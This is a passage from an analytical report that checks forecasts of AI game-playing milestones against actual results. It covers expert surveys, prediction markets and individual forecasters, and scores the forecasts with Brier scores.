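Traders on Manifold were already arguing in the comments about what would count. One asked whether the agent's rate of improvement should be measured by the clock or by the amount of play, which differ enormously for an agent that practises in thousands of copies at once. Another assumed that the agent must play in real time, because some of the selected games could be multiplayer. The *Portal* run would fail that requirement. A third asked whether an agent could qualify if it was bad at a game in a different way from a human. Someone also noted that, despite the question's title, an agent that first appeared in December 2028 would come too late.

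One trader anticipated the *Minecraft* run in a comment. The trader complained that language models couldn't play tic-tac-toe, then added that they could write a Python program that did. Whether writing such a program counts as playing is a matter of definition. The AI Village's organisers decided that it didn't and banned solvers in June. Faldor and colleagues built their whole experiment on programs, but these programs carried out the agents' plans and did not compute the winning strategy. This distinction matters most in games of pure calculation, where a short program can replace all the thinking the game was meant to test.

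The question on weakly general AI has a different problem, because its mathematics condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Today's models are far better at mathematics than a good school student, but they learned from huge collections of web text that almost certainly contain more than ten of these exams. Read literally, the condition disqualifies nearly every leading model, regardless of ability. The Turing test condition refers to a prize that no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent.

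The *Montezuma's Revenge* condition is similarly hard to judge. Its limit is in hours of play, so time spent reasoning while the game is paused should not count, and a model like GPT-6 Astra could probably explore 24 rooms in much less than 100 hours. But the criteria also require the system to "learn" the game, which in 2020 meant starting with no knowledge of it. A pretrained model may start with information about where the keys are, and whether it then learns the game during play or had already learned it in training depends on what "learn" means.

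When this question resolves may depend more on how strict the judge is than on how quickly agents improve. A strict judge could keep it open for years after a single model can do everything the four tests were supposed to measure, while a lenient one might accept an existing model once somebody runs all four tests on it. The April 2028 median combines both possibilities. The Manifold question depends less on the judge, because even a lenient one would need to see an agent learn a new shooter or flight simulator and play it as well as a beginner.

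## Expert surveys on game-playing milestones, checked against results

Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led surveys that ask AI researchers when AI will reach particular milestones. Nine of the original 32 milestones involve games or virtual worlds. One of them, playing a randomly selected computer game about as well as a novice, is among the most general. The wording has barely changed between rounds, so readers can compare the forecasts across rounds and with the results.

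### Who answered

For the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). A 2022 round drew 738 replies from researchers who had published at the same two conferences. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues widened the pool to six conferences and journals and offered participants $50. This time 2,778 people replied, 15% of those reached (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were coming soon.

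A separate team surveyed researchers in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. But the team reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, so its dates are hard to compare directly with those from the rest of the series.

A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the people who didn't reply may have held different views. Grace and her co-authors compared samples of both groups and found no sign of a large bias. However, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Respondents estimated when a milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The low response from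 industry matters here because people who work in such labs are well placed to judge this.

### How the answers become a median date

The survey asks about each milestone in one of two ways, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. Half of the respondents estimate the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability.

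The researchers then draw a smooth curve as close as possible to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

*F*ᵢ(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)*θ*ᵏ) ∫₀ᵗ *x*ᵏ⁻¹*e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*.

Here *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s chance that the milestone will be feasible within *t* years. The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The computer picks the *k* and *θ* that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. Finally, the researchers average the curves of all *N* respondents:

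*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*).

The median date is when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. If three respondents give a milestone a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being reached within ten years, the average is 50% and the median is ten years, even though two of the three gave probabilities far from 50%.

The method assumes that AI has not already reached the milestone and that it eventually will, because a gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and ends at 100%. When respondents to the 2023 survey wrote "never", the researchers entered 100 million years.

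Each respondent saw only a few milestones. In 2016, 44 people answered the question about a random computer game and 24 answered the one about *StarCraft*, with roughly a dozen of those 24 seeing each framing. A few unusual answers could therefore have noticeably moved the *StarCraft* median. In 2023, each milestone had around 250 answers.

### The nine milestones

In 2023, two people checked the 2016 forecasts against events. Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 milestones as of February 2023. Scott Alexander reviewed the surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*, for the magazine Asterisk, and made his own list of what had happened.

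The table gives the median year for each game milestone. "Both" means the figure combines the two framings, as Grace's papers do. "Years only" means the figure uses only the people who named years, as Levermore and Alexander did. The last column gives each milestone's status in early 2023, with "disputed" marking the two cases where a well-known system came close.

| Milestone | 2016, both | 2016, years only | 2022, years only | 2023, both | Outcome |
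|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new *Angry Birds* levels | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not met |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019, Pluribus |
| Beat the best *StarCraft 2* players half the time | 2022 | 2021 | 2025 | By 2033 | Disputed: AlphaStar, 2019 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not met |
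| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | Disputed: Agent57, 2020 |
| Explain a program's moves to a layperson | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | By 2033 | 2022, ChatGPT |
| Match a novice at a random game within ten minutes | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | Not met |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2026 | 2027 | 2035 | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players after as few games as they have played | 2034 | 2024 | 2032 | By 2033 | Not met |

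"By 2033" is imprecise because the 2023 paper names only the tasks with a median forecast more than ten years away. Of the nine milestones, only discovering the laws of a virtual world is among them. Among respondents who named years, none of the nine forecasts showed a statistically significant change between 2022 and 2023.

Poker is the clearest success. Pluribus beat a group of professionals that included a World Series of Poker champion, about half a year before the combined median forecast. It didn't enter the World Series itself, but Alexander writes that all three judges in his review accepted the result.

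The milestone about explaining moves came nearly four years early. Unlike most game milestones, it tests language more than play. The explanation only has to feel concise and complete to a layperson, so a fluent but false account of the program's reasons could pass.

### StarCraft and Atari

Whether the researchers were too cautious or too hopeful about games depends heavily on how two DeepMind systems are counted. AlphaStar reached the top league of *StarCraft 2* in 2019, with a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. If this counts, the milestone would have come almost three years before the combined median forecast. But the survey's definition requires a win rate of at least 50% against the best players, and a player can outrank 99.8% of the others and still lose most games against the champions.

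The survey also requires the system to play from "a video of the screen". AlphaStar received a list of the units in view, with their properties, so it never had to recognise them in a picture. This was a large advantage in a game where dozens of small figures overlap. Levermore first counted the milestone as met, but changed his mind after readers objected. In 2026, agents such as Lumine 2 can play commercial games from pixels, so playing from video is probably no longer the main obstacle, but no result shows one of them beating a *StarCraft* champion.

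The case for Agent57 is stronger. In 2020, DeepMind reported that Agent57 had scored above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari test set. If that counts, the milestone came five years early, but both reviewers marked it as unmet. One possible reason is that Alexander's list shortens the milestone to beating "the best human Atari players", a harder test than beating the survey's professional game testers. Another is the word "all", because Atari released many more games than the 57. Agent57 probably deserves at least partial credit under the survey's wording, since researchers chose the 57 games long before it existed and so could not have picked them to suit it.

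Agent57 learned extremely slowly. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience to pass the benchmark on every game. At 60 frames a second, that is

80 × 10⁹ ÷ 60 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 42 years.

The 20-minute milestone allows 72,000 frames, about a million times fewer. This explains why AI nearly reached the other Atari milestone in 2020 but still missed the 20-minute one three years later, even though the survey respondents had expected the 20-minute one first. They seem to have thought that beating novices at half the games would be easier than beating professionals at all of them, but for the agents of that time, the limit on practice was much harder to meet than the standard of play.

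Researchers made learning faster. EfficientZero, a 2021 system, reached a median of 109% of the human benchmark across 26 Atari games after two hours of play in each. That is six times the practice the milestone allows, but the benchmark is higher than a novice's score, so EfficientZero may not have been far from the milestone. Pretrained models are harder to judge because the survey rules out "game specific knowledge".

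### Angry Birds

The worst miss was *Angry Birds*, in which the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels before it reached any other milestone on the list. Their combined median forecast was mid-2019, so in 2023 the milestone was almost four years late. Respondents who named years gave it a 90% chance by 2022, and Alexander notes that it was the only one of the 32 milestones to miss such a confident forecast. The 2022 respondents again expected it before any other milestone.

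*Angry Birds* is hard for a program because a small change in the angle of a shot can decide whether a tower falls, and the player has only a few shots at each new level. But difficulty may not be the whole explanation, since the game mostly attracted entrants to an academic contest while the largest labs worked on Go and *StarCraft*. The survey question is about what a well-resourced lab could do if it tried, so the milestone could have been feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it.

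Levermore accepts this problem and treats a milestone as feasible only if someone had publicly achieved it within a year of the forecast date. This is the only practical rule, but it makes forecasts about neglected games look too optimistic. The same bias would affect any forecast about obscure games on Steam, because few labs have a reason to master them.

### Random games and virtual-world laws

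The random-game milestone allows less than ten minutes of play, after which the system must do about as well as a human novice. The system may train on other games, and the selection of test games includes difficult ones. The combined median forecast from 2016 is late 2028, which is still about two years away.

The milestone is easier to meet than the one in Manifold's question about 2028. The limit is on "game time", so a model could pause the game to think, as GPT-6 Astra did in *Portal*. It also needs to be feasible only for a leading lab with a year to prepare. But the wording doesn't specify how many random games the system must play or how often it may fail. If one or two successes were enough, the best agents of 2026 might already qualify. If the system must succeed in nearly every game, including fast ones that depend on many hours of earlier progress, 2028 may be too early. Under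 a standard between these extremes, the date forecast in 2016 looks reasonable, which is a good result for a prediction made before modern language models existed.

For the virtual-world milestone, an agent has to experiment in a simulated world and write down the differential equations that govern it. In the survey's example, the agent plays with a ball in a game engine and arrives at Newton's laws of motion. Newton's second law, for instance, is

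*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = *F*,

where *m* is the ball's mass, *x* its position and *F* the force on it. An agent could measure the position at short intervals, estimate the acceleration from the differences, and look for a formula that fits.

Neither reviewer thought AI could do this by 2023. It is probably feasible now, since the harness by Zeng and colleagues already works out the simpler rules of ARC-AGI-3 games in a similar way. If so, the combined median of 2031 was several years too late, and the 2023 survey's median of 2035 was even further off. But the survey's own example would be a poor test, because a pretrained model knows Newton's laws and could write them down without touching the ball. A fair test would need a world with unfamiliar physics.

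### The direction and size of the errors

Across all 32 milestones, the 2016 forecasts look good. Levermore estimates that the respondents expected about nine milestones to be met by February 2023, and counts ten that were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling the dates among the milestones gave 0.31, so the respondents also had some idea of which abilities would come first. Alexander found that six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later.

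Levermore adds that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The claim about games is fragile. His method rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents gave, which produces these scores for the nine game milestones:

- *Angry Birds*, *StarCraft* and 20-minute Atari each had a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whatever happened.
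- Poker had 90% and happened, which scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- Explaining moves had 10% and happened, which scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.
- The other four had 10% and did not happen, which scores 0.01 each.

The average score is 1.61 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.18, comfortably better than answering 50% to everything. If Agent57 counts, the score for all Atari games rises from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average becomes 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50%. Whether the respondents were good or bad at forecasting games therefore depends on how the word "all" is interpreted.

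Levermore's own revision had a similar effect. In a note on the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, he says that changing his verdicts on *StarCraft* and on explaining moves raised the overall score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase must come from explaining moves, because the *StarCraft* forecast was 50%, which scores the same whether or not the milestone was met.

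The errors have no consistent direction. On the strict verdicts, the game forecasts range from almost four years too late (explaining moves) to at least that much too early (*Angry Birds*). If Agent57 counts, the range extends to five years too late. These errors are modest for forecasts made in 2016, but they include only those that could be measured by 2023, which was too soon to detect an error of 15 years.

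Pluribus, AlphaStar and Agent57, which all reached milestones, could practise their games almost without limit. The milestones that were clearly unmet in 2023 mostly require good play after little practice, or on levels the system has never seen. Nine milestones are too few to prove a pattern, but this one fits the results from XLand and NitroGen, where agents did much better on what they had practised than on what was new.

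### How the question changes the answer

People who estimate probabilities for set years usually give later forecasts than people who name the year for a set probability. The two framings should give the same answer, since someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance within ten years should name ten years when asked for the 50% date. The gap is largest for what Grace calls high-level machine intelligence, a form of AGI in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the median forecast for it was 17 years away among respondents who named years and 34 among those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues weight the two framings equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

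For narrow milestones the effect is less regular. Levermore checked ten of them and found that the fixed-years framing gave later dates for five, including the random game, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. In the table, the Go milestone has a 2016 median of 2034 when both framings count and 2024 when only the named years do. Some of that gap comes from averaging curves instead of taking the middle answer, because averaging gives weight to people who expect a very long wait. The ten-year difference is larger than any of the forecasting errors measured so far.

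Wording can have an even larger effect. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds much like doing every task, but the median forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents had first estimated dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious about occupations. They may also have assumed that occupations involve more physical work.

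A carefully reasoned forecast would not shift by 69 years because of a word. Alexander suggests that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which supports his suggestion. Grace and her co-authors acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting. They also cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly, but note that averaging many poor guesses can produce a fairly good one.

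### Future dates for things already done

The 2022 round damaged the respondents' reputation. They gave a median of 2027 for AI winning at poker, which Pluribus had done in 2019. The survey included milestones AI had already reached so that its list would match the one from 2016. A respondent might reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and taken the question to mean something harder.

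Alexander tests this excuse with ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five more milestones, including explaining a program's moves. No public system had met these when the respondents answered, so the questions were not a trick. Respondents' median forecasts for reaching them ranged from four to ten years. By the survey's definition, the right answer was close to zero, because a leading lab was about to do all five. Across the whole list, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order.

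He suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the year. If this fully explained the forecasts, every date would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas none would have slipped if respondents had kept to their original dates. The median slip was three years across all 32 milestones and five years for the nine in the table, so the game forecasts were closer to a fixed wait than the others were.

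Some of the shift to later dates was justified. AI had not met the *Angry Birds* milestone by 2022, so a later date was the only sensible answer, and researchers had reason to expect slower progress on the remaining games because they had seen the big labs turn from games to language. In a journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents to the later surveys placed 15 of the 18 tasks compared further into the future than respondents had in 2016. But slow progress can't justify a 2027 date for poker, where AI had already succeeded.

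In the *FAQ*, which answers critics of the surveys in general, Grace accepts that people should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates". Grace argues that decisions about AI rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unspoken ones. This is a fair defence of surveying researchers, but it gives little support to any particular year. For the random computer game, the respondents who named years expected a ten-year wait in 2016, and a mostly new group expected the same wait six years later, after AlphaStar, Agent57 and GPT-3.

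## Forecasts by individuals and crowds, checked against results

Unlike most survey respondents, individual forecasters often explain their dates, so readers can check their reasoning as well as the result. Crowds on sites like Metaculus can revise their estimates as news arrives. Individuals and crowds have both made forecasts about games since 2017. Some of these forecasts overestimated progress and others underestimated it, sometimes on the same game.

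### Montezuma's Revenge

In July 2017, Anthony (2017) asked Metaculus users, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* By the time the question closed in August 2018, 90 users had made forecasts, and the final estimate was June 2019.

OpenAI beat that date by seven or eight months. Its *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* presented the first agent to exceed average human performance on the game. The agent sometimes found all 24 rooms and could finish the first level without human demonstrations. Willison (2018) shared the news on his blog that day, in *31st October 2018*. If "competency" means the level of an average player, the crowd was too cautious. It expected a wait of about ten months from the closing date, but the wait was eleven weeks.

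The forecasters had reason for caution, because an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* almost never earns points by accident. OpenAI's method, Random Network Distillation, gives the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places. A network *f* with fixed random weights turns each screen *x* into a list of numbers, and a second network *f̂* learns to predict them. The extra reward is the prediction error,

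‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖².

The error is large for screens the agent has rarely seen and shrinks as they become familiar. The agent therefore has a reason to enter a new room even if the game awards no points for it.

Less than four weeks later, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported a score of two million points. The best earlier algorithm had averaged 11,347. Go-Explore records the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores onward. Irpan (2018) pointed out that the version that scored two million relied on a lot of knowledge about the game. The version without that knowledge scored about 35,000, and told places apart by shrinking each screen to 8 by 11 pixels in eight shades of grey.

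In early 2021, Metaculus users forecast how high the record would go without such knowledge, and this time they were too hopeful:

- Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asked about January 2022. Its 42 forecasters had a median of 80,950 and a lower quartile of 46,770.
- Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked about February 2023. Its 35 forecasters had a median of 1.08 million and a lower quartile of 137,400, and they gave a 39% chance of a score above 1.5 million.

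The answer to both questions was 43,791, below the lower quartile of the forecasts each time. The second median was about 25 times too high. Go-Explore had already scored millions of points using special knowledge, so forecasters may have assumed that someone would soon do the same without it. But nobody improved the record in the thirteen months between the two dates. Researchers had less reason to keep working on the game once agents could beat an average player, and a forecast based only on what is technically possible will not account for this.

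### Scott Alexander's forecasts from 2018

In 2018, Scott Alexander published predictions for the next five years, which he graded in Astral Codex Ten (2023). He expected AI to win at increasingly complicated games and people to dismiss each win as a "cool parlor trick" with no bearing on real life. He gave AI a 70% chance of beating a top human player at *StarCraft* by 2023, and later judged that it had.

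Alexander's *StarCraft* forecast requires only a win against "a top human player", and AlphaStar had beaten professionals by early 2019. AI Impacts' *StarCraft* milestone has stricter conditions, so whether it has been met is still disputed.

Six of Alexander's AI predictions have a single probability and a yes-or-no outcome:

| Prediction for 2023 | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
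| People can hail a self-driving car in at least one US city | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| People can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| AI beats a top human player at *StarCraft* | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| MIRI, an AI safety organisation, still exists | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

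The average score is 0.06, which is very good. With the stricter verdict on *StarCraft*, it would be 0.13. Alexander gave himself an A for AI but an F for US politics, where he had put only a 1% chance on the Supreme Court overturning *Roe v. Wade*. That one mistake scores 0.98, nearly three times the total for all six AI forecasts. A good record on AI can therefore be a poor guide to a forecaster's judgement on other subjects.

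### A 38% chance by the end of 2026

The 2020 forecast about random Steam games, which appeared under *Delegate a forecast*, can now almost be judged. Ought had offered to spend up to an hour on each question readers submitted, with Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland doing most of the forecasting. A reader asked when an AI would match a casual first-time player at such games without having trained on them. Ought's forecaster gave a very uncertain answer, and the reader then explained why they put more weight on early dates.

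The reader had a spreadsheet of several models, each weighted by how much they trusted it. Together these gave an 18% chance by the end of 2026. The model with the most weight assumed that progress depends mainly on computing power. Nobody knew how much an agent would need, so the reader treated every order of magnitude (factor of ten) as equally likely, up to 18 orders above the level of 2020. On that assumption, the chance that *k* more orders of magnitude would be enough is

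*k* / 18.

The reader expected three to five orders of magnitude in five years, which gives 17% to 28%, and settled on 20% for this model.

They then raised the overall figure from 18% to 38%, largely because of a trend they saw in GPT-3 and in DeepMind's game-playing programs from AlphaGo to MuZero. In each case, researchers had removed human knowledge and specialised design, made a fairly simple network much larger, and got better results.

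Nobody has tested an agent on a representative sample of Steam, but the answer for 2026 is very probably no. Lumine 2 has made progress in unfamiliar commercial games but hasn't been shown to play them as well as a casual beginner, and GPT-6.2 Astra's human-level results on new games come from turn-based puzzles. If the answer stays no until 31 December, the original 18% will score 0.03 and the adjusted 38% will score 0.14. The adjustment would then have made the forecast worse, though a single result wouldn't be enough to show that it was unreasonable.

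The trend behind the adjustment held only in part. Large, simple networks kept improving, and most game-playing agents are now based on them. But developers of the best agents for commercial games added human knowledge, in the form of thousands of hours of human play, rather than removing it. Lumine 2, the agent that finally became competent with a keyboard and mouse, has only about nine billion parameters, so its competence did not come from sheer size.

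The forecast is weakest in what it implies for the years after 2026. The reader's median was about 2040 because they believed that spending was growing at least tenfold a year and that this growth would soon have to stop. Computing power has grown more slowly than that. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and by June 2024 Epoch AI put the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁵, an increase of about 3.6-fold a year over four years.

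Slower growth lowers the chance of early success but makes the money last longer. With growth of 3.6-fold a year, the reader's own model would add about three percentage points to the probability of success each year, but their forecast adds only 12 points between 2026 and 2040, less than one a year. Growth could still slow, but someone using this model today should expect success well before 2040 unless they have another reason to expect a delay.

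### Games as a training ground

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Developers would do this by combining a pretrained model with the reinforcement learning used for earlier game-playing agents. They would then train bigger models on more games. By 2026, people would have AI companions that played video games with them and chatted about the game, with new games added every month.

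Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, interviewed Kokotajlo about how his predictions had turned out. Kokotajlo was right that AI agents which use computers and work for long periods would arrive in 2025, but he called his account of how developers would build them "totally wrong". Developers combined language models with reinforcement learning, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead of games. His account implied that general game-playing agents would arrive before useful office assistants, but the assistants came first.

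Kokotajlo explains the missing game companion by its cost. A model has to process a constant stream of images to play most video games, and he had not considered how little a company would earn from the feature. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose each screenshot takes 1,000 tokens and the model looks at five a second. An hour of play then takes

1,000 × 5 × 3,600 = 18 million tokens.

At an assumed $1 per million tokens, this costs $18 an hour, so a $20 monthly subscription would cover little more than an hour of play. Lumine 2 weakens the cost objection for the coming years because it runs on the player's own graphics card.

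Kokotajlo was too cautious about Diplomacy itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI first beat humans at the game in late 2022. However, developers had trained that system, Cicero, specifically for Diplomacy, and Kokotajlo recalls that it matched human players only when they didn't know they were playing an AI. Cicero therefore lacked the general skill that the next step in his story required.

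*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is an outside assessment of the whole story up to 2024. It rated 19 of 35 predictions totally correct, with the share falling from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The record is impressive for a detailed story, but it also shows how quickly such stories become less reliable. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for individual events, so his predictions can't be given Brier scores.

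*My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023), a less well-known forecast, came closer to describing how developers would use virtual worlds. It predicted that virtual environments would become more common in training general-purpose models during 2025, and that models would learn inside video games and virtual machines by 2026. The first prediction clearly came true, as the market for copies of websites and office software shows. The second is true at least of virtual machines, and SIMA 2 has practised inside video games.

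The author gave each prediction a probability of roughly 40% to 70%, so a prediction that came true has a Brier score between 0.09 and 0.36. In an early review of the predictions for 2023 and 2024, the author judged 13 to be at least mostly right, 6 to be at least mostly wrong and 3 to be debatable. The 13 make up 59% of the total, which is close to the middle of the stated range. The author admits that many of the earliest predictions were trivial because they looked only three months ahead.

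### One achievement on Steam

Some forecasts were too early even though they set a very low bar. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews a prediction that by the end of 2023 a "weak" AGI could play a randomly selected Steam game and usually earn at least one achievement. Many games award the first achievement, a badge for reaching a particular goal, for something as simple as finishing the tutorial. The author gave the prediction an F. At the end of 2025, they thought AI still couldn't quite do this, though it might be getting close.

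The author had also predicted that AI would match a human expert on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the end of 2023. The best score by then was 84.3%, against about 90% for a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the author gave the prediction a B+. AI came close to an expert standard in mathematics on time, but missed what sounds like a beginner's standard in games by at least two years. Difficulty using a screen may explain the difference. In the AI Village's first contest, agents failed mostly because they misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place, problems that hardly matter in a written mathematics test.

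The Steam prediction came without a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. It also counts as correct if nobody runs the test but it is "obvious" that AI could pass. This keeps the forecast from failing just because the big labs don't run the test, but it leaves the result to the author's opinion. A fair test would now be fairly cheap, since anyone with a suitable graphics card could run Lumine 2 on a hundred random games and count the achievements.

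### Forecasts that nobody may ever test

Some predictions set such careful conditions that they are expensive to test. In a discussion under *2023 in AI predictions*, one participant doubted that, by 2033, AI would finish *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* after spending less than 100 hours on Zelda games and reading no guides to this one. The participant thought it would struggle to plan and solve puzzles in a new, fairly complex world. Agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* had not changed the participant's mind, because they made progress in each new room by trying random things and remembering what worked.

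Another participant expected AI to succeed before 2033, and guessed a 25% chance within two years if developers made a serious effort. They imagined a language model with vision choosing each step and a second model, trained to follow instructions in many games, carrying it out. The SIMA Team later paired Gemini Pro with SIMA 2 in much the same way, so the participant's reasoning about the design was good, even if the date turns out to be wrong.

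But the 25% applies only if someone makes the effort. The participant who gave it noted that a strict test would require a new language model trained without any material about Zelda games. The task also has no obvious economic value, and games had gone "out of fashion" among AI developers for reasons other than difficulty. A forecast like this may therefore never be scored, even if it is well reasoned.

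Ajeya Cotra suggested a less demanding demonstration in a discussion of AI timelines, and it became the basis of the Manifold market on whether AI could learn an unfamiliar type of game within an hour. In July 2025, the market price implied a 26% chance of success before 2026. The market's creator had already clarified that a single new type of game would be enough.

On this generous reading, the first Lumine may have done it that year, when it went from the action game *Genshin Impact* to the turn-based game *Honkai: Star Rail*. But the two games may be too alike in other ways to count as different types. The 26% forecast scores 0.07 if Lumine does not count and 0.55 if it does.

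### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published a list on Planned Obsolescence of two tasks in each of five areas, one easier and one harder. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by 31 December, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August she assessed AI's progress on the tasks, also on Planned Obsolescence. Confusingly, she uses "falsified" to mean that AI has done the task. When she calls the Pokémon prediction falsified, she means that AI has done a task to which she had given an 80% chance.

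| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
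| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel of similar quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top mathematics or theory journal | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

The Pokémon forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The *Slay the Spire 2* forecast will also score 0.04 if no agent has done the task by the end of the year, and 0.64 if one has. Success looks unlikely. The January wording rules out training on guides to the game, special training to play it well and a harness made for it, and the agents Cotra discusses fell far short of a top player even with such a harness. In August, Cotra described the human opponent as a top player with 50 hours of practice, which the January version did not specify. The change doesn't affect the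 verdict so far, but it could if an agent got close.

A score for all ten needs some reference point. If events given an 80% chance really happen 80% of the time, each forecast has an expected score of

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16,

and the same is true at 20%. If we count the visual novel and the mathematics paper as done and everything else unfinished in August as failed, Cotra's average is 0.22. If AI also manages the birthday party and the short film by the deadline, it falls to 0.10. The final score therefore depends heavily on two tasks that have little to do with game playing and on how strictly Cotra judges them.

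Cotra assessed the tasks with a lot of help from two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's assessment was that the birthday party had probably happened somewhere without anyone documenting it. Cotra agreed instead with Sol's assessment that it probably hadn't happened. Fable also helped assess a Pokémon forecast that its own run had helped to settle, so a human check was important.

Overall, Cotra found that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, progress expected to take twelve months would take eight or nine. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her forecasts, playing and designing games were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule. But she warns against automatically raising the odds of more extreme events, because she picked the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for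 AI.

Her forecasts for 2025 are another reason not to assume she is always too cautious. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, but she underestimated leading AI companies' annualised revenue, which reached $30.5 billion rather than the roughly $17 billion she expected. Lowering her 2026 forecasts because of the 2025 benchmarks would have made the Pokémon and Olympiad forecasts less accurate, since AI had done both tasks by August.

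### Which forecasts people remember

Four of these game forecasts have a single probability and a fairly clear verdict: Alexander's on *StarCraft*, the adjusted one on Steam, and Cotra's two. If nothing changes by the end of December, their average score will be

(0.09 + 0.14 + 0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.08.

This looks excellent, but four forecasts are a tiny sample, and the forecasters judged three of them themselves. Forecasters who keep careful records and publish their mistakes are also probably better than average, and most people who make predictions about AI never revisit them.

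Luck can produce an impressive record too. Suppose 100 people each guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about three people should have perfect records. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

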